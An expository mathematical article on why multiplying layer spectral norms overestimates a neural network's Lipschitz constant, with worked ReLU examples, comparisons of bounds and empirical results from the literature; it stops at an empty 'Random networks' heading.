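# Products of Layer Spectral Norms as Upper Bounds on the Lipschitz Constant of Neural Networks

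## Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Nobody has a fast way to compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers usually compute an upper bound by finding the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, then multiplying these factors. This product bound takes little compute, but for ordinary trained networks it can be too large by orders of magnitude.

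Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that theorems bounding a classifier's error on unseen data contain the Lipschitz constant or the product used in its place, and that a smaller value gives a better guarantee. Robustness certificates contain it too, because a network whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes cannot change its prediction until the input has moved some minimum distance.

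### The basic terms, on a network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each coordinate separately. The usual choice in this literature is ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

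Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, give an example with two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1,0)$, the first matrix produces $(1,-1,2)$, ReLU turns this into $(1,0,2)$, and the output is $-1+0+2=1$. The activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. At this input, the first and third units are on and the second is off.

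The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x,y.$$

Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. The function $3t+5$ has Lipschitz constant 3 and $|t|$ has constant 1, while $t^2$ has none, because its slope grows without limit. For an input $(x,y)$, the example network simplifies to $x$ when $2x>y$ and $y-x$ otherwise. Moving from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,2)$ raises the output from 1 to 3 over a distance of $\sqrt2$, a ratio of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. No pair of inputs gives a larger ratio, so $\sqrt2$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with the inputs restricted to a stated region. On a ball of radius 0.5 around $(1,0)$, the network returns $x$, so its local constant there is 1.

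The spectral norm of a matrix $W$, written $\|W\|_2$, is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, the maximum of $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ over nonzero $v$. It equals the largest singular value of $W$. For instance, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3. In the example network, $W_1$ stretches vectors along $(0.82,-0.57)$ the most, by a factor of $\|W_1\|_2\approx2.96$. $W_2$ is a single row, so its spectral norm is its length, $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

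The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs at one point, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The function $(x,y)\mapsto(x^2,xy)$ has Jacobian $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$ at the point $(1,2)$. A small step $v$ away from a point changes the output by about $Jv$, so the spectral norm of $J$ measures the most that the function stretches small steps from that point.

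### The constant as the largest Jacobian norm

Rademacher's theorem states that a Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use it in the form

$$L(f)=\sup_x\|J(x)\|_2,$$

where the supremum runs over the points at which the Jacobian exists. It is not hard to see why. A derivative is a limit of the ratios $\|f(x)-f(y)\|/\|x-y\|$, none of which exceeds $L$, so no Jacobian norm exceeds $L$ either. In the other direction, walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and add up the changes in the output. Each small step contributes at most its own length times the largest Jacobian norm. (A line that happens to run along a crease in the function needs a slight nudge first.) Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved a general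 version, which covers functions with several outputs and with creases, other ways of measuring distance, and local constants.

For a ReLU network the Jacobian has an explicit formula. ReLU has slope 1 where a unit is on and slope 0 where it is off. Let $D_k(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $k$ that is on at input $x$ and a 0 for each that is off. The chain rule then gives, for a network with $K$ weight matrices,

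$$J(x)=W_K\,D_{K-1}(x)\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1.$$

At $(1,0)$, the example network has $D_1=\mathrm{diag}(1,0,1)$ and the product is $(1,0)$, with norm 1. At $(0,1)$, only the second unit is active and the product is $(-1,1)$, with norm $\sqrt2$. The Jacobian is constant within each region where the activation pattern stays the same, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over these regions.

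The formula can fail on the boundaries between pieces. At $(1,1)$, the first two units of the example have input exactly zero. If we count both as off, the formula gives $(2,-1)$, whose norm $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ is larger than the true constant, and the network has no such gradient anywhere. Geuchen and colleagues built the network to show this. Jordan and Dimakis give an even smaller example. The function $2t-\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ is just $t$, with slope 1, but the software library PyTorch sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at $t=0$. They also proved that this can happen only for a set of weights and biases of measure zero, so it is more of a concern for hand-built examples than for trained networks.

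### Deriving the product bound

Take one layer without its activation, $T(x)=Wx+b$. The difference between two of its outputs is

$$T(x)-T(y)=Wx+b-Wy-b=W(x-y),$$

so the bias cancels and the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly $\|W\|_2$. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so applying it to each coordinate has constant 1. What remains is the rule for composing two functions $g$ and $h$:

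$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(y))\|\le L(g)\,\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le L(g)\,L(h)\,\|x-y\|.$$

Applying this rule once for each layer and each activation gives

$$L(f)\le\|W_K\|_2\,\|W_{K-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2.$$

For the example network the right-hand side is $1.73\times2.96\approx5.13$, about 3.6 times the true constant.

The biases can affect a network's Lipschitz constant even though they do not appear in the product bound. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, point out that the biases help determine which activation patterns occur. For example, the one-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-\mathrm{ReLU}(t))$ with $b=1$ has Lipschitz constant 1, since its output falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. With $b=-1$, the outer unit is never active, so the output is always zero and the Lipschitz constant is 0. Both networks have the same weights, so any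 bound that depends only on the weights is the same for both, and the product bound is 1.

Luo and colleagues list the Lipschitz constants of activations other than ReLU as 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Scaman and Virmaux had listed the sigmoid's constant as 1, which leaves the product bound valid but larger than necessary. GELU's constant exceeds 1, so leaving it out makes the bound false. Ten GELU layers multiply the product by about 3.4.

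The derivation also extends to other kinds of layer. A convolution is a linear map, so the spectral norm of its very large matrix replaces $\|W\|_2$. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of some function $\phi$, contributes a factor of at most $1+L(\phi)$. Luo and colleagues note that standard dot-product self-attention, the core of transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A standard transformer therefore has no global product bound, so most work on the bound concerns fully connected and convolutional networks.

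### Where the bound came from and why it became the default

Scaman and Virmaux trace the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, as far as they know, to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). That paper drew attention to adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies them. Szegedy and colleagues used the product of the layers' spectral norms to explain how such a small change could matter. If every layer can stretch a perturbation several times over, one too faint to see at the input may be large at the output. They computed the norms for AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier. The norms ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the product of all eight was about 790,000, leaving out the network's normalization layers.

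They did not treat this figure as proof that adversarial examples exist, because the product is an upper bound and the network may never stretch any perturbation by that much. A small value does rule out adversarial examples, at least for perturbations below a corresponding size. Since only a small value is conclusive, the tightness of the bound is important.

The bound became popular largely because a layer's spectral norm is easy to estimate. The standard method, power iteration, takes any starting vector $u$, multiplies it by $W$ and rescales the result to length 1, then multiplies that by $W^\top$ and rescales again. Each round turns $u$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the length just before the final rescaling is the estimate. For the matrix $W_1$ above, starting from $(1,0)$, one round gives 2.944 and two give 2.962, which is correct to three decimals. The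 estimates approach the norm from below, so a certificate that relies on them may be invalid.

During training, one round of power iteration per update is enough, because the weights change little between updates and the vector $u$ left over from the previous one is already almost right. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) uses this shortcut to control the Lipschitz constant of the discriminator, the network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its estimated spectral norm, which makes every factor in the product, and therefore the bound, about 1. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) applies the same shortcut to classifiers, but caps each norm instead of setting it to a fixed value. According to *Spectral Normalisation for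 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method adds two matrix-vector multiplications per normalized layer to each forward pass during training, and no computation afterwards.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the product "arguably the most popular" Lipschitz bound for large networks but warn that it can be overly conservative. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) still uses it, with the same short derivation, and after each update scales down any layer whose norm exceeds a chosen cap.

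### Four quantities in a fixed order

The largest Jacobian norm over a finite set of inputs, such as the training data, is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because the true constant is the supremum of that norm over all inputs. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) track this lower bound alongside the product of spectral norms, which is an upper bound. The true constant lies between the two.

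The other is the formal global Lipschitz constant, a name that comes from Wang and colleagues. Take the Jacobian formula and let the diagonal matrices be anything at all, with each unit free to be on or off regardless of the others:

$$L_{\text{formal}}=\max_{D_1,\dots,D_{K-1}}\|W_K\,D_{K-1}\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1\|_2.$$

The maximum now includes activation patterns that no input produces, so it is at least as large as the true constant. It is also at most the product bound. The norm of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their norms, and a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has norm at most 1. For a ReLU network, then,

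$$\max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2\;\le\;L(f)\;\le\;L_{\text{formal}}\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2,$$

where $S$ is any finite sample of inputs that avoids the creases. The bounds that semidefinite programming produces fall between the last two.

All four differ for the example network:

| Quantity | How it arises in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | inputs $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, both on the piece where the output is $x$ | 1 |
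| True Lipschitz constant | the steeper piece, where the output is $y-x$ | 1.41 |
| Formal global Lipschitz constant | first two units on, third off | 2.83 |
| Product bound | $1.73\times2.96$ | 5.13 |

The activation pattern behind the third value is impossible, because the first unit is on only when $x>y$ and the second only when $y>x$. The formal constant includes this pattern anyway, so it is twice the true constant. A better sample would raise the sampled estimate to the true constant, since the gradient has norm 1.41 at any input with $2x<y$, except on the crease $x=y$.

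The slack can also come entirely from the last step, between the formal value and the product bound. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) writes the absolute value as a network, $|t|=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. Its slope is $-1$ or $1$ everywhere except at zero, and no combination of on and off units gives a steeper slope, so the sampled, true and formal values are all 1. However, each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The factor of 2 arises because the layers' directions of greatest stretch do not line up once ReLU has acted between them.

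## Why multiplying layer norms overestimates the constant

For a network with a single weight matrix, the product bound is usually exact. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove this for almost every square matrix followed by an activation layer and for every square matrix preceded by one. The proof only needs an input at which every unit has its steepest slope. With ReLU, such an input turns every unit on, so the Jacobian there is the weight matrix itself.

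Slack needs a second weight matrix. A network with one input, ten hidden units and one output is enough to show most of the ways it arises:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}(-1)^{i+1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i).$$

This network is a variant of a construction by Kuang and colleagues. The first weight matrix is a column of ten ones, and the second is a row whose entries alternate between 1 and −1. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt{10}$, so the product bound is 10. As $x$ grows, unit 1 switches on at $x=1$ and the output rises with slope 1. Unit 2 switches on at $x=2$ and cancels that slope, so the output goes flat. The remaining units repeat this pattern in pairs up to $x=10$, after which all ten units are on and the slope stays zero. The steepest slope is 1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The formal global Lipschitz constant, which allows any combination of on and off units, is 5, reached when only the five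 units that add to the output are on.

### Directions of greatest stretch that do not line up

Each weight matrix $W_k$ stretches its first right singular vector $v_k$ the most and sends it to the direction of its first left singular vector $u_k$. Scaman and Virmaux point out that a network reaches the product bound only if each activation layer maps $u_k$ to $v_{k+1}$, the direction that the next weight matrix stretches the most. An activation layer has limited ability to do this because its Jacobian is diagonal, so it can shrink individual coordinates but cannot mix them.

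Here is a case where it cannot help at all:

$$f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}x\right).$$

Both matrices have spectral norm 3, so the product of their norms is 9. But together they multiply each coordinate once by 3 and once by 0.5, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.5.

A theorem of Scaman and Virmaux puts a number on the loss. Let $r_k$ be the ratio of the second singular value of $W_k$ to the first, and let

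$$m_k=\max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^{n_k}}\left|\langle\sigma\cdot v_{k+1},\,u_k\rangle\right|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of units in layer $k$ and $\sigma$ multiplies the vector coordinate by coordinate. So $m_k$ is the best alignment that any setting of the gates can achieve, and it is at most 1. Then

$$L(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2\;\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\sqrt{(1-r_k-r_{k+1})\,m_k^2+r_k+r_{k+1}+r_kr_{k+1}}.$$

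(They state it for SeqLip, their own improvement on the product, which is never below the true constant.)

The proof splits each matrix into its leading direction and everything else, so a perturbation can cross the activation layer by four routes. The expression under the root is the sum of the bounds on their contributions. The route that uses the leading direction in both layers contributes at most $m_k^2$. Leaving layer $k$ by the leading direction and entering layer $k+1$ by another direction contributes at most $r_{k+1}(1-m_k^2)$, and the reverse contributes at most $r_k(1-m_k^2)$. Using other directions in both layers contributes at most $r_kr_{k+1}$.

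When the second singular values are negligible, only the leading singular directions contribute, and each activation layer multiplies the bound by $m_k$. Larger second singular values quickly make the theorem uninformative. If both ratios equal $r$, the root is at least 1 for every $r$ above $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, so it cannot lower the bound, however badly the leading directions line up. The bound can be loose even for smaller ratios. In the diagonal example, where $m_1=0$ and both ratios are $1/6$, the theorem lowers the bound from 9 to 5.4, still well above 1.5.

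Scaman and Virmaux show that if the two directions are drawn independently and uniformly at random, $m_k$ tends to $1/\pi\approx0.32$ as the layer gets wider. The best gates keep the coordinates where $u$ and $v$ have the same sign and delete the rest, or the other way round, which gives the same limit. To calculate this limit, we can replace the random directions with suitably rescaled vectors of independent standard normal numbers. The average absolute value of a standard normal number is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average absolute product of two is $2/\pi$. Half of the products are positive, so keeping only those gives half of $2/\pi$, which is $1/\pi$.

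For a network with five weight matrices, and therefore four activation layers, the product bound would be $\pi^4\approx97$ times larger than SeqLip. Scaman and Virmaux call this the best improvement one can hope for from SeqLip, because the leading directions of real layers are not independent and the gap between singular values may be small. They also tested the predicted rate on networks built to satisfy the assumptions, with 100 units per layer, random singular vectors, a first singular value of 1 and all others equal to $r$. The product bound for these networks is 1 at any depth, while SeqLip falls with depth and, for small $r$, closely follows the predicted rate.

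The $1/\pi$ is also a best case because the gates in the lemma are chosen with full knowledge of both vectors. If a random half of the gates were on, the positive and negative terms would nearly cancel, and the alignment would shrink towards zero as the layer grew wider.

In the ten-unit network, both matrices have a single nonzero singular value, so $r_1=r_2=0$ and the theorem gives its strongest bound. The entries of $u_1$ are all equal, those of $v_2$ alternate in sign, and the two vectors are perpendicular. Deleting the negative terms from their inner product raises the alignment to $1/2$, so the theorem gives $10\times\tfrac12=5$, which equals the formal constant.

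### Gates that can close but not reverse

The remaining factor of two between 5 and 10 arises because, as Syed and Hu observe, the product bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation and does not use the fact that ReLU, sigmoid and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1. A general 1-Lipschitz activation may have slope −1. If the gates on the five units that subtract could be set to −1, all ten units would push the output the same way.

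With a different activation, the ten-unit network can reach a slope of 10 without any change to its weight matrices. Suppose the absolute value replaces ReLU, and the biases are shifted so that the five adding units have their corners at 1 to 5 and the five subtracting units at 6 to 10. The slope is then exactly 10 for $x$ between 5 and 6. So a method that uses only the weights and the fact that the activation is 1-Lipschitz cannot give a valid upper bound below 10 for the original network. A smaller bound requires using the activation's slope range.

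Kuang and colleagues make the same point with two units, $\sigma(\mu x)-\sigma(\lambda x)$ with $\mu>\lambda>0$. Take $\mu=2$ and $\lambda=1$. If $\sigma$ is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is 1. If we know only that the slope of $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, the best available bound is 3. Knowing that the slope lies between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to 2, because subtracting the second unit then cannot increase the slope.

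The $1/\pi$ lemma contains this factor too. If gates could also flip signs, two random directions would reach an alignment of $2/\pi$, because every coordinate product could count as positive. This alignment is below 1 because corresponding coordinates differ in size. The further factor of $1/2$ arises because a ReLU gate can zero out a negative product but cannot make it positive.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, turn the restriction into algebra. They use the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\tfrac12(t+|t|)$. In terms of gates, a diagonal matrix $D$ of zeros and ones becomes $\tfrac12(I+Z)$, where $Z$ has entries 1 and −1. With one hidden layer,

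$$W_2DW_1=\tfrac12W_2W_1+\tfrac12W_2ZW_1,$$

and so

$$\|W_2DW_1\|_2\le\tfrac12\left(\|W_2W_1\|_2+\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2\right).$$

Half of the Jacobian is thus the same at every input, and that half reflects any cancellation between the two matrices. In the ten-unit network, $W_2W_1 = 5 - 5 = 0$, so the bound is $\tfrac12(0+10)=5$.

For a network with $\ell$ hidden layers, the expansion has $2^\ell$ terms, and *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) gives a short proof of this general case. Only one term is the full product of norms, with weight $2^{-\ell}$. Every other term multiplies at least two neighbouring matrices together before taking a norm, so parts of them can cancel. If the matrices align perfectly, all the terms are equal and the average equals the product of norms.

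In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) also attribute the looseness to treating the linear map and the activation separately. They construct networks in which the layer norms and their product exceed 1, although the network has a certified Lipschitz bound of 1.

### Activation patterns that no input produces

Treating the gates as free to switch independently explains the fall from 10 to 5, but explaining the fall from 5 to 1 requires the biases. All ten units receive the same number $x$, and their biases make them switch on in order, so whenever unit 9 is on, units 1 to 8 are on too. As a result, only 11 of the 1,024 conceivable activation patterns occur. These do not include the pattern that gives the formal constant, in which the odd units are on and the even ones are off.

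If the weights stay the same but the biases are reordered so that the adding units switch on at 1 to 5 and the subtracting units at 6 to 10, the slope rises to 5 before falling again, and the true constant is 5. If all ten units switch on at the same point, they cancel everywhere and the true constant is 0. The product bound is 10 and the formal constant is 5 in all three cases.

Any valid bound computed from the weights alone must therefore be at least 5 for this network, even in the original order, where the true constant is 1. This applies to methods much more sophisticated than the product, including LipSDP, a semidefinite program whose matrix condition contains the weights but no biases (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*). If the layer has an even number $d$ of units instead of ten, the product is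 $d$, the formal constant is $d/2$ and the true constant is still 1, so the unavoidable error of a weight-only method grows with the width of the layer.

The product can also overestimate the constant when activations are smooth. Kuang and colleagues pair up tanh units with opposite output weights, so that ten units form five pairs and the product is again 10. If the two units in each pair have the same bias, the output is constant. Shifting the bias of one unit in each pair by 1 raises the true constant to at least $5\tanh^2(1)\approx2.9$. The true constant can vary more with sine units, because their slopes range from −1 to 1. Ten sine units with equal biases and all weights equal to 1 reach the product bound of 10. Shifting every other unit by half a period makes their sum zero for every input.

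Biases are not the only thing that makes patterns unreachable. A unit is dead if no input turns it on, and Kuang and colleagues build a dead unit without any biases:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)).$$

The inner ReLU's output is never negative, which means the outer ReLU's input is never positive. The network therefore outputs zero for every $x$ and its Lipschitz constant is 0, while the product bound is $10^6$. The formal constant is also $10^6$ because it includes the case where both units are on.

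One might dismiss this as a defect that a simple check would catch. A second construction of theirs shows why the check is not simple in general. Suppose a unit deep in the network has output $h$, and the next two layers compute

$$z=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(b-a-\mathrm{ReLU}(h-a)\right)$$

with $a<b$ and a huge weight $\alpha$. For $h$ below $a$ the result is constant, and for $h$ above $b$ it is zero. Only between $a$ and $b$ does $z$ change, and there it changes very steeply. To know whether the weight $\alpha$ matters, we have to know whether any input brings $h$ between $a$ and $b$, which depends on everything in the earlier layers.

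In deep networks these effects compound. Pintore and Després examine a ReLU network that approximates $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. It uses a hat function $g$, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and falls back with slope −2. The network composes $g$ with itself again and again, and subtracts the $r$-fold composition, divided by $4^r$, from $x$. With six hidden layers its true Lipschitz constant is 1.98. The product of norms is 2,049. (They measure vectors by their largest coordinate here, not by Euclidean length, which makes no difference to the true constant because the network has one input and one output.)

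Much of the gap comes from the hidden layers, because each one that applies $g$ once more has norm 4 but makes the function only twice as steep, since the two ReLU units that form the hat are never on together. The rest comes from misalignment between the hidden layers and the output layer. The output layer multiplies the steep six-fold composition by $1/4^6$, and that layer's norm is about 1 only because of a separate unit that carries the running sum. The product multiplies this norm by the hidden layers' large norms as if they all acted on the same coordinates.

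### The multiplied-out weights do not give a lower bound

Removing the activations from a network leaves the linear map $W_K\cdots W_1$. Its norm is easy to compute but is not always a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) uses it as one, alongside the product of layer norms as an upper bound, and cites Combettes and Pesquet for the lower bound.

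Combettes and Pesquet do call this norm "the lower bound", but the inequality that they state is a different one. For three layers, it reads

$$\|W_3W_2W_1\|_2\le L_{\text{formal}}\le\theta\le\|W_3\|_2\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2,$$

where $\theta$ is their averaged bound. The first step holds because having every unit on is one of the patterns in the formal constant's maximum. The true constant does not appear in the chain at all. It is also at most $L_{\text{formal}}$, but it can lie on either side of $\|W_3W_2W_1\|_2$. The dead unit settles the matter: the multiplied-out weight is $-10^6$, and the true constant is 0.

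An upper bound close to the norm of the multiplied-out weights is close to the formal constant, but not necessarily to the true Lipschitz constant. The norm is a valid lower bound on the true constant if some input turns on every unit, because it is then the Jacobian norm at that input. Even then, the lower bound may be useless. The ten-unit network, for example, has all its units on for $x>10$, where the slope is 0, so the lower bound is also 0.

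Combettes and Pesquet prove that when no weight is negative, the multiplied-out norm, otherwise only a lower bound, is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Opening a gate can then never decrease an entry of the Jacobian, so no pattern of gates gives a larger norm than having them all open. For ReLU this bound is exact, because an input with large enough positive coordinates turns on every unit whose value depends on the input.

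### Rescaling a unit without changing the function

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for any positive $c$, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's function. However, this rescaling can change the product bound. If we apply it to unit 1 of the ten-unit network with $c=100$, the first matrix becomes $(100,1,\dots,1)^\top$, with norm 100.04, and the second becomes $(0.01,-1,1,\dots,-1)$, with norm 3.00. The product increases from 10 to about 300.

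Larger values of $c$ increase the product bound in proportion, and Kuang and colleagues conclude that any ReLU network has an exact equivalent with an arbitrarily large product bound. Scaling all the units of a layer by the same $c$ leaves the product unchanged, because the two norms change by reciprocal factors. A large product may therefore reflect only how the weights are scaled, rather than the function the network computes.

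None of this affects the formal constant. Gate matrices and scaling matrices are both diagonal, so their order does not matter, and the factors $c$ and $1/c$ meet and cancel whatever the gates do. The same algebra gives something useful for activations such as tanh, where rescaling a unit would change the function. For any positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ and any gates $D$,

$$W_2DW_1=(W_2\Lambda)\,D\,(\Lambda^{-1}W_1),$$

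so $\|W_2\Lambda\|_2\|\Lambda^{-1}W_1\|_2$ is a valid bound for every 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each coordinate separately. One can then look for the $\Lambda$ that makes it smallest.

How much rescaling tightens the bound depends on the network. The two-unit function $\sigma(2x)-\sigma(x)$ has a product bound of $\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt2\approx3.16$, and the best rescaling lowers it to 3. For the original ten-unit network, rescaling cannot lower the bound below 10. Each unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight has absolute value 1 under any rescaling. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layer norms is at least the sum of these ten absolute values, which is 10.

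### Layers that undo one another

The product can be loose even with no activations, when one layer stretches a direction and a later layer shrinks it back. For example,

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

are inverses of each other, so the two-layer linear network $W_2W_1x$ returns its input and has Lipschitz constant 1. Each matrix has norm 3.30 and the product is 10.9. Rescaling the two hidden units helps only in part: the best choice gives 6.2.

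Kuang and colleagues analyse this for linear networks of any depth with square matrices that satisfy $W_L\cdots W_1=I$. The relevant quantity is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. They prove that the product bound equals the true value of 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, which for an invertible matrix means that it stretches all directions equally. The main step is short. Since the layers other than $W_L$ multiply out to $W_L^{-1}$,

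$$\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2\;\ge\;\|W_L\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\|_2\;=\;\|W_L\|_2\,\|W_L^{-1}\|_2,$$

and the right-hand side is the condition number of $W_L$. The same argument works for every other layer, because the matrices still multiply to the identity if we move them around in a cycle. So a single badly conditioned layer is enough to make the product large, no matter how well behaved the others are.

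This is a toy model, as Kuang and colleagues acknowledge, because a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can. It is useful because it isolates slack that has nothing to do with gates or biases. It also implies that this slack is avoidable, because for some weights that compute the identity, the product of layer norms is exactly 1. Training can therefore in principle remove the excess without changing the function.

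The result does not hold for matrices of other shapes. Both matrices in the ten-unit network have only one nonzero singular value, so each has condition number 1, but the product of their norms is still ten times the Lipschitz constant.

### When the product is exact

For a ReLU network, the product bound equals the Lipschitz constant if and only if, at some input, there is a direction $v$ that meets the following conditions at every layer. $W_1$ must stretch $v$ by a factor of $\|W_1\|_2$. Every unit where $W_1v$ has a nonzero coordinate must be active, because an inactive unit would set that coordinate to zero and shorten the vector. $W_2$ must then stretch the resulting vector by a factor of $\|W_2\|_2$, and so on to the output. If these conditions don't all hold at any single input, the product bound is too large.

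Aligned layers can satisfy these conditions. If we change the signs in the ten-unit network so that every unit adds to the output, the function becomes $f(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)$. The norms don't change, so the product is still 10. Now $u_1$ and $v_2$ are the same vector, and every input above 10 turns on all the units, so the slope there is also 10.

Orthogonal layers also meet the alignment condition. A square orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W=I$, preserves the length of every vector, so every direction is a direction of maximum stretch. Wang and Manchester list several ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training, such as taking the matrix exponential of $V-V^\top$ for an unconstrained square matrix $V$.

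With ReLU, though, the bound can still be loose even when every weight matrix is orthogonal. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ has weights 1 and −1, which are orthogonal as 1×1 matrices, so the product bound is 1, but its output is always zero. Activations that preserve the length of small steps avoid this problem. Two examples are the absolute value and MaxMin, which sorts each pair of coordinates. Both have orthogonal Jacobians wherever they are differentiable. If a network uses such an activation and all but one of its weight matrices are square and orthogonal, its Jacobian has the same norm as the remaining matrix at every input where the Jacobian exists. The product bound is then exact, whatever the remaining matrix is.

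## How large the overestimate is in random and trained networks

To judge how loose the product bound $P$ is, researchers compare it with a lower estimate $\ell$, the largest Jacobian norm they can find at any input. With $L$ for the true constant,

$$\frac{P}{\ell}=\frac{P}{L}\cdot\frac{L}{\ell}.$$

The first factor on the right is the overestimate. The second is at least 1 and depends on how thorough the search was. So if the ratio between the two estimates is 1,000, the product of spectral norms is at most 1,000 times too large.

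A tighter upper bound on the same network gives a minimum for the overestimate. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network with 100 units per layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its product bound was 26.78, and a semidefinite program gave a valid upper bound of 17.88, so the product is at least about 1.5 times the true constant.

### How good the lower estimates are

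The simplest lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm over the training set. Khromov and Singh found that the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over pairs of training points is a looser estimate. For a small network late in training, the pairs gave 8.8 and the Jacobians gave 19.4.

Gradient ascent cannot find inputs where a ReLU network is steeper, because the Jacobian norm is constant on each linear piece and its gradient there is zero. With two inputs, one can try a fine grid of points. In higher dimensions, Scaman and Virmaux used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum.

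Two experiments on two-dimensional data show how far these estimates can fall short. Khromov and Singh trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 45 points from three overlapping classes until it classified all of them correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 when a million grid points were searched, while the product was 389.1. The training points almost suffice here because they lie close to the class boundaries, where the function is steepest. In one of Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer networks, however, the training data gave 10.0, annealing 5.8, and grid search 17.1. An error of a factor of two or three matters little when the product is a thousand times too large, but it would matter for the 45-point network, where the product is only 2.7 times the grid estimate.

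Khromov and Singh also tried to raise the lower estimate in higher dimensions. For a one-hidden-layer network, they added the test set and a million weighted averages of pairs of data points, and the result stayed much closer to the original lower estimate than to the product. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they perturbed every training image adversarially, which changed the estimate by at most 6% in either direction. Because all these inputs are close to the data, the experiments support the lower estimate as a measure of what Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm in the region where data occur. They are weaker evidence about the true constant, which also covers inputs unlike the data.

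### Random networks

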